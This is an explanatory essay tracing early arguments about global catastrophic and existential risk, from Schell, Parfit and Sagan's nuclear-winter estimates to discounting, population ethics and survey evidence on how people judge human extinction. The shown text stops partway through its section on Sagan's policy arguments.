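# Global catastrophic risk as a category: the early arguments of Sagan, Ng, Bostrom and Beckstead

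## What counts as a global catastrophic risk, and what the early arguments assume

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts are the usual examples. People have long feared such events, but the idea of treating them as a single subject, with its own arguments about how much they matter, is fairly recent. It comes largely from a few texts published between 1982 and 2013 by a journalist, an astronomer, an economist, a judge and several philosophers. These writers argued that catastrophes threatening all of humanity deserve far more attention than their low probability would suggest.

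The claim that a disaster that might kill everyone is more than a very large disaster needs an argument, because counting deaths does not support it. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), the astronomer Carl Sagan compared a nuclear war that kills several hundred million people with one that kills everyone on Earth. He thought the difference between them was much greater than the difference in deaths. He reported that some people saw only a tenfold difference, which is correct as a count of deaths, since fewer than five billion people were alive in 1983. Writers in this literature mostly agree with Sagan, but they rely on different assumptions.

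### Recovery, collapse and extinction

Humanity has survived global catastrophes before. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone and how likely it is. The population grew rapidly over the following century.

Civilization could collapse without humanity going extinct. Most people depend on states, trade, power supply and industrial farming to stay alive. If these failed together, a great many people would die, but the survivors might number in the millions. They might rebuild within a few centuries, or never. Sagan distinguished between the end of civilization in the Northern Hemisphere, a fall of the human population to prehistoric levels, and human extinction.

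Extinction means that nobody is left who can survive and have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause it, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and defeat their attempts to respond. Even a very high death rate may not be enough. He cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, whose descendants are alive today.

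In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "existential risk" to cover extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A collapse without recovery therefore counts, but the 1918 influenza does not. "Global catastrophic risk" is a broader and vaguer term. Authors set different thresholds for it, and the 1918 influenza meets only some of them.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economics of valuing the future by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, gives the example of an even chance of $50 or $150, which has an expected value of $100. By the same calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so by this measure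 removing that risk is better than saving one million people for certain.

Most people would rather have a sure $100 than the $50-or-$150 gamble, even though the two have the same expected value in dollars, because the step from $100 to $150 does less for them than the step from $50 to $100. If welfare rises with the logarithm of money, a common assumption in economics, the gamble is worth only about as much as a sure $87. Adding up expected *welfare* avoids this problem, because it already accounts for the diminishing usefulness of money. But someone who dislikes gambling with welfare itself, or with lives, disagrees with the authors who rely on expected value.

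The probabilities are probably the weaker input to the expected value calculation. Human extinction has never happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability from past cases. For engineered diseases, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers judge the chance of extinction extremely low but don't rule it out, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Expected values computed from such estimates vary just as widely.

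### Whose welfare counts

The calculation above counts only people now alive, and on that basis extinction is only a very large disaster. That assessment changes if we also count future people, which here means people who will exist only if humanity survives.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains in total, including the welfare of additional people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in any case. Suppose a catastrophe kills 8 billion people and prevents 80 billion later lives. If all these lives count equally (ignoring that the living have already had part of theirs), the loss is 88 billion lives on the total view and 8 billion on a person-affecting view. The expected loss from the one-in-a-thousand risk discussed earlier is then 88 million lives or 8 million. A longer future would increase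 only the total-view figure.

On a person-affecting view, extinction is still bad because dying early is normally bad for those who die, but the absence of future people is not a further loss. In an essay left unfinished at his death in 2017, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether it would be bad if human history ended because there were no future people. He noted that even optimists, who think most lives are worth living, could answer no by accepting the principle that an outcome cannot be worse unless it is worse for someone.

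Each side has a well-known difficulty. The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces to a principle in Parfit's 1984 work. If only total welfare matters, a large enough increase in population makes up for any loss in quality of life. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion, and two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks the second world higher.

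Person-affecting views face a difficulty when our choices determine who will exist. Parfit imagined one woman who can spare her unborn child an illness by having treatment, and another who can have a healthy child instead of a sick one by postponing her pregnancy. He thought both ought to act, for equally strong reasons. But the second woman's delay benefits nobody who would have existed anyway, because a later conception produces a different child. Someone who holds a person-affecting view has to explain why the second woman should wait, or accept that she has no such reason.

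Some other views lead to quite different conclusions about extinction. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, covers five families of view. One family judges populations by their average welfare. If ten people with a welfare of 5 join ten others who also have 5, the total rises from 50 to 100 but the average stays the same. On that view, a long future adds nothing unless later people live better than earlier ones. Critical-level theories count only the welfare above some baseline, so with a baseline of 2 the same ten people add 30 rather than 50. Counting future people therefore involves more than one decision, though the early texts can easily be read as if it were a single one.

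### Two reasons for discounting the future

Even someone who counts future people may give their welfare less weight because it lies far off, which economists call discounting. With a constant annual rate *r*, a benefit *t* years away gets the weight e^(−*rt*). At 1 per cent a year the weight after a century is 0.37, and at 3 per cent it is 0.05. Any positive rate, if it never falls, eventually reduces the weight to almost zero.

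Most discount rates that economists quote apply to goods and combine two considerations, which Greaves sets out with the Ramsey equation, *r* = δ + η*g*. The growth rate of consumption is *g*, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its usefulness as people get richer. The product η*g* discounts goods because an extra dollar is expected to do less for our richer descendants. Only δ, the rate of pure time preference, discounts their welfare itself, merely because it comes later. In the climate debate, William Nordhaus used a discount rate of 5 per cent, of which pure time preference made up only 1 percentage point.

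With pure time preference of even one per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 22,000 deaths a thousand years from now. The main argument against pure time preference is impartiality, since curing a headache does the same good in one year as in another. Greaves adds the example of Sarah, who could live either in this century or in the next. Suppose she would be slightly better off in the later life, and nobody else would be affected. With a positive rate of pure time preference, we may then have to call the later life the worse outcome, although it is better for her and worse for no one.

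The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate by arguing that morality lets people favour those close to them, and that we may favour the present generation as we favour our own families. He also calculated that, under seemingly plausible conditions, a zero rate would oblige us to save more than two thirds of our income for people who will be richer than we are. Critics answer that Arrow's point concerns how much morality can demand of us, and that a permission to favour our own children does not make other children's welfare less valuable. This answer seems right, but it leaves open the practical question of how much the present generation must give up.

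The other reason for discounting is that we may not survive to enjoy the benefit, so the weight on a future year is the probability that humanity lasts that long. In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious on measures that may involve our destruction?*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1991) worked out the implications of a constant extinction hazard rate, which is a fixed probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's life expectancy is 1,000 years. At 1 per cent, the chance of lasting a century is below 37 per cent, which Ng thought too gloomy.

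The two kinds of discounting have the same mathematical form, and writers sometimes confuse them. Greaves's table of published rates lists 0.1 per cent as the pure time preference of Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of climate change, but Stern chose that number to allow for the chance of extinction. An annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent would leave humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years, according to the essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*.

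The difference matters because we can reduce a hazard. If welfare stays at today's level, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and there is no pure time preference, the whole future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare. Permanently halving the hazard raises this to 2,000. With a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, the future is worth about 91 years, and halving the hazard raises this to about 95. The same reduction in risk is therefore worth 1,000 years of present welfare without pure time preference, but only about four with it. Most of the case for treating extinction as special depends on rejecting pure time preference or keeping it very small.

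### Warnings from the nuclear age, 1947 to 1955

Long before anyone applied these tools to the question, physicists had said that humanity might destroy itself. In February 1947 Edward Teller, who had worked on the atomic bomb, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one could imagine an atomic war whose effects "will endanger the survival of man". As Time summarized it in *The New Improved Attack*, his reasoning was mainly about fallout. Future bombs might be a thousand times as powerful as those of the last war. Radioactivity from the tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, had reached the United States within about a week, too weak to hurt anyone, but a release a hundred thousand or a million times as great off the Pacific coast would endanger the whole country. This argument concerns the fate of one nation rather than the survival of man, and Teller later abandoned the larger worry,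 writing in *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962) that a third world war "would not destroy mankind".

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb. All its members opposed an all-out effort. They explained that the bomb's explosive power had no natural limit, because its makers could always add more deuterium, a cheap fuel, and a ship could carry a bomb too heavy for any aircraft. The majority wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage, and they were alarmed by the possible worldwide effects of radioactivity from even a few such bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote in a separate statement that the weapon's very existence was a danger to humanity as a whole.

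The committee gave better than even odds of a working hydrogen bomb within five years and compared hydrogen and fission bombs by area destroyed per dollar, but it gave no numerical estimate of the danger to mankind. President Truman overruled the committee within months. The public could not read its reasoning until much later, when the physicist Herbert York discussed the newly declassified report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

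The most public of the warnings began as "Man's Peril", a radio talk that Bertrand Russell broadcast on the BBC on 23 December 1954, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. He then sought a joint statement from leading scientists. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) came close to the distinction that later authors would build on. They wrote that if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries, but a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They added that experts called the worst results possible, but that none called them certain.

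Yet they did not ask how much worse the second outcome would be. They mentioned the "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom" that humanity could still choose, but they appealed mostly to the living. They complained that "mankind" felt vague and abstract, and that people failed to grasp that the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. This was a sensible way to move readers in 1955. It also means that the manifesto's argument does not depend on any view about people who would never be born, so a reader with person-affecting views could sign all of it.

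The attempts to say what extinction would cost came later, in these texts:

- Jonathan Schell (1982), *The Fate of the Earth*: a journalist's case that extinction differs from mass death.
- Carl Sagan (1983), *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*: nuclear winter, with a number for the people who would never be born.
- Derek Parfit (1984), *Reasons and Persons*: a short argument that losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone.
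- Yew-Kwang Ng (1991), *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious...*: a model of humanity's expected welfare over all future time.
- Nick Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*: a definition, a classification and a rule of thumb for action.
- Richard Posner (2004), *Catastrophe*: a judge's attempt to apply cost-benefit analysis.
- Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, editors (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*: the Oxford volume that brought the hazards together under one name.
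- Nick Beckstead (2013), *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*: a doctoral thesis that examines the philosophical premises one at a time.

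## Schell (1982) and Parfit (1984): why losing everyone is worse than losing almost everyone

In the first part of *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell, a writer for *The New Yorker*, reviewed what scientists then knew about the effects of a war fought with thousands of megatons of nuclear explosives. He thought blast and radiation were extremely unlikely to kill everyone directly. He worried more about ecological damage, above all through the ozone layer. Nuclear explosions put nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone and so let more ultraviolet light reach crops, insects and the single-celled organisms at the bottom of the ocean's food chain.

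Schell concluded only that a full-scale war could end the species, and he built his moral argument on that possibility. He granted that extinction might even be unlikely, because the war might never come, the two sides might hold back some of their weapons, the damage might be moderate, or nature might withstand it.

### Two losses

Schell argued that if a nuclear war killed everyone, we would lose all future generations as well as the people now alive. He thought the loss of future generations was in a sense the larger one, and that people overlook it because the deaths alone are already more than anyone can take in.

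Schell described two catastrophes to separate the two losses. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable planet and perhaps one day restore the population. In the second, a substance sterilizes everyone on Earth and does no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day," he wrote, but the species would die out.

The sterilization case removes the early deaths and almost isolates the loss of the future. But people who wanted children could not have them, and the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it. These losses to the living may explain some of the horror that readers feel at the case.

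Schell borrowed an idea from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt to explain why the future matters. Her "common world" is everything that people share across generations, such as institutions, cities, works of art and science. It survives the death of any individual, but extinction would end it. Schell also argued that humanity's worth can't be measured, because things are useful, just or beautiful only to people. In his view, humanity is the source of all worth, so we can't weigh it against freedom or any other single good.

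Schell used this against the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had written in 1958 that all human life could be staked for the sake of a life worth living. Schell replied that humanity, unlike a single person, has no others to die for. The Cold War question of whether it would be better to be "red or dead" has a similar gap. McMahan (1986) pointed out that it leaves out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

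### A fraction of infinity

Schell used what he called a mathematical analogy to address the low probability of extinction. He argued that the risk may be a fraction, but the stake is, humanly speaking, infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that we have no right to gamble, and that we must act as though we knew for certain that using nuclear weapons would end the species.

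If extinction is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-million chance of it has the same infinite expected loss as an even chance, so expected-value reasoning gives us no reason to reduce the risk from one to the other. This is a problem for Schell because he also held that the danger can never fall to zero. People will always know how to build the bombs, and states could rebuild their arsenals even after complete disarmament. Every policy therefore leaves some chance of extinction, and treating the loss as infinite gives us no reason to prefer disarmament to an arms race. Treating it as very large but finite avoids the problem, because halving the probability then halves the expected loss. Sagan took that approach a year later, when he estimated how many people would never be born.

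An infinite stake would also seem to justify any crime that made extinction slightly less likely. Schell rejected this inference. He warned that governments already abuse human rights in the name of national security, and might feel entitled to commit far worse abuses if they claimed to be defending the species. He noted that in the 1970s the Soviet authorities had begun to accuse their critics of wrecking détente. I think the charitable reading is that Schell used "infinite" to say that we must not gamble with extinction, and never meant it as a quantity to calculate with.

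### Parfit's three outcomes

Where Schell had called humanity measureless, Derek Parfit compared the sizes of losses. His discussion of extinction takes up only a page or so of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in the last section of the last chapter. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* reproduces the three outcomes he compared:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population
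- a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent

Parfit assumed that everyone would rank these outcomes in this order. He thought the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He expected most people to think the opposite, because the 99 per cent war already causes nearly all the deaths.

Parfit's reason was the length of the possible future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors of a war that kills 99 per cent of people rebuild, almost all of civilized history may still lie ahead, and killing them too would prevent it. Parfit compared this possible history to a day of which only a fraction of a second has passed, since five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to less than half a second of a day.

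Parfit explained why people with different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the total sum of happiness, and extinction would remove nearly all the happiness there could ever be. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction is terrible because the highest achievements would have come in future centuries. This argument doesn't depend on how many people will live, but it assumes that the best work is still to come. It resembles Schell's appeal to the common world, although Schell wrote more about what we inherit and Parfit about what people have yet to make.

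The passage fits the rest of the book. In the part reprinted as *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit called the ethics of future generations the most important part of moral theory, because he expected the next few centuries to be the most important in history. He also summed up many of his conclusions by saying that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal, a line Adams (1989) made the starting point of his review, *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* Parfit's argument about extinction is impersonal in this sense, because he compared whole outcomes without asking who would be worse off in them.

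### The argument on the total view

On the total view, Parfit's ranking follows if the survivors would recover. Suppose there are 8 billion people today and, as in the earlier example, 80 billion later lives, and that all lives count equally. A 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion people and leaves 80 million. If those 80 million would have rebuilt and had the same 80 billion successors, killing them too would mean the loss of 80.08 billion more lives, about ten times as many as the 99 per cent war kills. A longer future would make the ratio larger.

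The assumption about recovery matters a great deal. Suppose the survivors recover with probability *p*, and that if they fail there are no later lives at all. If *F* is the number of future lives in billions, the expected losses are:

- from peace to the 99 per cent war: 7.92 + (1 − *p*)*F*
- from the 99 per cent war to extinction: 0.08 + *pF*

When *F* is very large, the deaths of people now alive hardly affect the comparison, and the ratio of the losses approaches *p*/(1 − *p*). With a 90 per cent chance of recovery, going from the 99 per cent war to extinction is about nine times as bad as going from peace to the 99 per cent war. With a 50 per cent chance, the two losses are nearly equal. Below 50 per cent, the 99 per cent war already destroys most of the expected future, so the majority whom Parfit disagreed with are right that the step from peace to that war is the greater loss.

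So even someone who accepts the total view must think recovery is more likely than not, and be quite confident of it to agree that the difference is "very much" greater. The future lives must also be worth living on the whole, because the total view would count their absence as a gain if they contained more misery than happiness.

### What remains on a person-affecting view

Someone who holds a person-affecting view can agree with Parfit about the length of the future and the chances of recovery, but deny that the non-existence of future people makes the outcome worse. They therefore leave future lives out of the comparison. The 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion people, and extinction would kill another 80 million, about a hundredth as many. On this view, the appeal to achievements also fails, at least in its impersonal form, because no one is worse off if a symphony is never written.

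Schell noticed this difficulty two years before Parfit's book. He wrote that extinction looks like the greatest possible misfortune, yet it "doesn't seem to happen to anybody", because the living will be dead and the unborn cannot miss a life they never had. He answered that the living experience extinction now, as a shadow over their whole lives.

That is a real harm, and we can count it on a person-affecting view, but it comes from the *threat* of extinction. An extinction that nobody foresaw would not cause it, and false reassurance would remove it without reducing the risk. So this answer doesn't establish that the absence of future generations is itself a loss. Elsewhere Schell assumed that it is, when he argued that even a unanimous decision by the living to die would be wrong because it would also cancel the innocent generations to come.

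The common world gives a better person-affecting reason. Much of what people do, from raising children to scientific research, is meant to outlast them. If extinction makes these efforts pointless, it may make the lives of people now alive go worse, including those who die before the end. Suppose the harm to each of the 8 billion is a fraction *s* of the harm of an early death. Going from the 99 per cent war to extinction is then as bad as 0.08 + 8*s* billion deaths, compared with 7.92 billion for the 99 per cent war. Extinction is the larger step only if *s* is above 0.98. I doubt that many people think the failure of their projects after their death is almost as bad as dying early. This reason makes extinction worse than a count of deaths suggests, but not by enough to support Parfit's ranking.

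Person-affecting views and the total view both give us strong reasons to prevent nuclear war. They differ more over the value of a shelter that would keep a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe that killed everyone else. On a person-affecting view, such a shelter is worth a few thousand lives. On the total view, it might be worth more than preventing a war that kills billions, if its occupants could repopulate the Earth.

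Parfit's example of the woman who could postpone her pregnancy raises a difficulty that also affects public policy. In *The Further Future*, he imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy. People live somewhat better for two centuries, and then a catastrophe kills and injures thousands, who would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives were still worth living, the risky policy was not worse for any of them.

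This is a good reason to look for a principle that doesn't require a particular victim, but it doesn't establish the total view. We might have a duty to ensure that any future people live well, but no duty to ensure that there are future people. On that view, the risky energy policy would be wrong, but the absence of future people would not count against extinction.

### What people say when asked

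Psychologists can test Parfit's guess about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They replaced Parfit's 99 per cent with 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

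The researchers ran the study with 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They also recruited 71 people, largely through effective altruism channels, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They used five versions of the question, but the students and the existential-risk group saw only two. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

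| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic: the catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| It sterilizes people instead | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Basic, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors have a very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

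As Parfit expected, more than three quarters of the British and American participants in the basic version thought the larger difference was between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to sympathy for the victims, which keeps attention on the immediate deaths, and to neglect of the long-term consequences. They designed the zebra and sterilization versions to weaken the focus on immediate harm. The sterilization version, which is close to Schell's thought experiment, clearly raised the share of British participants who thought the larger difference was between 80 per cent dead and everyone dead, but the increase in the United States narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

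I'm less sure what the reminder shows. In it, the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, but also told them that humanity could recover if some people survived. Someone who had expected a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people to end civilization for good could change their answer on learning this, even if they had already considered the long term. In the version with a very good future, the researchers told participants that humanity would recover. Some participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and about 60 per cent of the Americans disagreed with Parfit, so neglect of the future is probably not the whole explanation.

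The percentages also leave out everyone who gave an unexpected ranking, about one in six British participants in the basic version. If we count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures still rise, from 19 per cent in the basic version to 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent with the very good future. But participants judged only which difference was greater, so the experiments don't show how many people would accept Parfit's stronger claim that it is *very much* greater.

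In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier work by asking people how likely extinction is and how much priority preventing it deserves. They did not repeat the three-outcome comparison. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Yet the median American participant thought the probability would have to reach 30 per cent, and the median Chinese participant 40 per cent, before prevention should be society's highest priority, whereas Schell thought the mere possibility was enough.

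The stated thresholds may not mean much, though. Coleman and colleagues first asked some Americans about a risk of killing everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than a control group did. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value didn't change priorities either.

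Both teams relied largely on online panels, which may not represent the public well. ORI plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on the same subject as part of *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025.

Coleman and colleagues also asked Americans why extinction would be bad. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first is closer to Parfit's appeal to achievements than to his appeal to the sum of happiness.

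## Sagan (1983): nuclear winter and the people who would never be born

Schell had thought the greatest danger to the species would come from damage to the ozone layer. A year later, Carl Sagan had a second reason to fear extinction, because he and four colleagues had calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze whole continents. This effect became known as nuclear winter.

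Nuclear winter was a new idea in 1983. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), Paul Crutzen and John Birks first described what smoke from a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere in 1982, but they did not work out how far temperatures would fall. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan did so in a study known by their initials as TTAPS, which *Science* published in December 1983. That winter Sagan explained the results to general readers in a *Foreign Affairs* article, where he also estimated how many people would never be born.

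### How smoke would cool the ground

Sunlight normally passes through the air and warms the ground. Soot is dark, so a layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs the light before it reaches the ground. The air around the soot heats up, while the ground cools because it receives less energy than it gives off. Warm air lying above cold air mixes very little, and Sagan expected this to keep the smoke aloft longer than TTAPS had calculated. Bombs that explode at ground level, such as those aimed at missile silos, would add fine dust to the stratosphere.

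Nuclear tests before 1963 had released hundreds of megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) without causing such cooling. Sagan explained that the tests were spread over many years and took place in deserts, on coral atolls and on tundra, where they started no fires.

The TTAPS model was one-dimensional. The researchers treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, in which particles could rise, sink and fall out but not spread sideways. For each imagined war, they estimated the smoke and dust, then calculated how much sunlight would get through and how the surface temperature would change as the air cleared.

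Sagan listed enough assumptions to reconstruct much of the smoke estimate for the main case, a 5,000-megaton war. The case assumes that 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn, with 1.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and that 3.6 per cent of the fuel turns into smoke, producing about 124 million tonnes. Another 12,000 square kilometres of inner city add about 13 million tonnes. Wildfires and other sources bring the total to about 225 million tonnes, the figure given in the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered.

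In the model, the average temperature of northern land areas then fell to about −23 °C, some 35 degrees below normal. Average daylight across the hemisphere dropped to a few per cent of its usual strength, a level at which many plants can barely make enough food to survive. For comparison, Sagan noted that the Tambora eruption of 1815 cooled the world by only about 1 °C, and that severe frosts the next year gave 1816 the name "the year without a summer".

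TTAPS examined several dozen wars, and Sagan presented five of them. In the two "severe" cases, the researchers chose less favourable but still plausible values for uncertain quantities such as the amount of dust.

| Case | Total yield (megatons) | Targets | Explosions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (baseline) | 5,000 | military sites and cities | 10,400 |
| 11 | 3,000 | military sites only | 2,250 |
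| 14 | 100 | cities only | 1,000 |
| 16 ("severe") | 5,000 | military sites only | 700 |
| 17 ("severe") | 10,000 | military sites and cities | 16,160 |

The 100-megaton attack gave perhaps the most unexpected result. It used 0.8 per cent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals and burned the centres of 100 cities, yet it darkened the hemisphere about as much as the baseline war. This was partly because TTAPS assumed that 3.3 per cent of the material burned in these city centres would rise as smoke, three times the share they used for inner cities in the baseline. The claim that a small war could cause a nuclear winter therefore depended heavily on how cities burn, which researchers still disagree about.

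### From cold to extinction

A long freeze in the Northern Hemisphere would kill enormous numbers of people, but not necessarily everyone. Sagan concluded that extinction was possible when he considered other effects as well.

Sagan began with food, arguing that a temperature drop of 12 to 15 °C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States, even if farms and transport still worked. Countries that depend on imported grain would starve even if no bombs landed on them. Survivors who turned to fishing or wild plants would find these failing too, since darkness could kill the plankton that marine animals ultimately live on.

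Sagan also expected soot and dust to cross the equator within weeks, because sunlight absorbed by the smoke would change the circulation of the whole atmosphere. This matters because he thought farming might otherwise continue at first in Argentina, Australia and South Africa. The TTAPS model could not simulate this spread, because its particles moved only up and down. Sagan relied on other evidence, including an early three-dimensional Soviet simulation that he called very crude.

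Survivors would face cold, radiation, toxic smoke, disease and, once the air cleared, stronger ultraviolet light. Sagan feared that together these would do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. He pointed out that nobody had tested the combination, even on organisms in an aquarium. He took this ignorance as a reason for more concern, because the effects that earlier studies of nuclear war missed had almost always made the outlook worse.

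Forty biologists met in April 1983 to assess the TTAPS results. The paper that followed, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (Ehrlich et al., 1983), stated that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded". Sagan was one of its 20 authors. A longer summary that he quoted in *Foreign Affairs* makes this conclusion conditional on the war setting off a wave of extinctions at least as severe as the one that ended the dinosaurs.

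Knowing that something cannot be excluded tells us very little about how likely it is. By the end of his article, Sagan wrote of "a real danger of the extinction of humanity", although he had added no further biological evidence. He was more careful in a September 1985 talk, published as Sagan (1986), *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*. There he called the biologists' wording properly cautious and stressed that they had not said extinction was guaranteed.

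### Five hundred trillion people

Sagan estimated the stakes in one paragraph. Some people saw only a tenfold difference between a limited war and extinction. He replied that if we must express extinction as a number, we should include the people in future generations who would not be born.

Sagan assumed that the population stays constant, that people live for about 100 years, and that humanity lasts ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes. With about 5 billion people alive at any time (a figure he left unstated), this gives 500 trillion future people, one million times the 500 million or so who might die in a more limited war.

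The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact inputs. If humanity had only 10,000 years ahead of it, there would still be 500 billion future people, a thousand times as many as the war kills. After a single century, the number of future people equals the number now alive. The ratio stays near ten only if humanity has little time left anyway or future people count for very little.

Sagan also chose an easier comparison than Parfit did a year later. He compared extinction with a war that kills perhaps a tenth of humanity, and assumed that such a war would not prevent future generations from existing. He therefore didn't need to ask whether a few survivors could rebuild, which is the main uncertainty in Parfit's comparison.

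He seems to have had reservations about using a number at all. He introduced it with "If we are required to calibrate extinction in numerical terms", and went on to name other measures of the loss:

- culture and science
- the evolutionary history of the planet
- the significance of the lives of all our ancestors who contributed to the future of their descendants

Schell and Parfit also wrote about culture and science. Sagan's point about ancestors is more unusual, because it concerns people who have already lived. Someone with a person-affecting view could perhaps accept it, since our ancestors did exist, but would have to explain how an event can make things worse for people long dead. Sagan did not develop the idea. He summed up all these losses by calling extinction "the undoing of the human enterprise".

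### What the calculation leaves out

Sagan gave no probability of extinction, either from nuclear war in general or from a war of a given size. His ratio of one million compares two outcomes as if each were certain. To compare the risks, suppose a war is sure to kill 500 million people and also has a probability *p* of ending humanity. The expected number of future people lost is then *p* × 500 trillion.

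| Probability of extinction, given the war | Expected loss of future people | Compared with the 500 million deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 billion | 1,000 times as many |
| 1 in 1 million | 500 million | equal |
| 1 in 1 billion | 500,000 | a thousandth as many |

All three probabilities are consistent with saying that extinction cannot be excluded. If the probability is one in a thousand, nearly all the expected harm of the war comes from the loss of future generations, but if it is one in a billion, that loss hardly matters compared with the direct deaths. Sagan came closest to addressing this when he wrote that it is wise to contemplate the worst, "especially when its probability is not extremely small", but he didn't say what probability he would count as extremely small.

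In his 1985 talk, Sagan compared the uncertainty to Russian roulette. Someone holding a revolver to their head would hardly act differently if they learned that one chamber was loaded rather than five. The comparison suits severe cooling, which was a serious possibility according to most of the studies he cited. It helps less with extinction, because one loaded chamber already means a one in six chance of death, and we would need to know whether the chance of extinction is one in six, one in a million or one in a billion.

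Sagan also counted unborn people without giving a reason that might persuade someone who disagreed. On a person-affecting view, the 500 trillion future people do not count, and the people who saw a tenfold difference are right. The figure gives a life ten million years from now the same weight as a life today. With a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, the 500 trillion would count for about as much as 5 billion present people. Sagan fixed the length of the future, whereas Ng later let it depend on an extinction hazard rate.

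The article concerns only nuclear war. Sagan knew of other possible threats to humanity. In 1985 he told an audience that an asteroid or comet had probably killed the dinosaurs by filling the air with fine particles. But he used that impact to show what such particles can do, and didn't suggest that people should study or prevent impacts for the same reason they should study or prevent nuclear wars. His arithmetic would apply equally to any cause of extinction.

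### A threshold for nuclear arsenals

Most of the article is about policy, where Sagan made little use of his estimate of 500 trillion future people. He recognized that the prospect of even more deaths would not change some policymakers' minds, so he also argued from military strategy.

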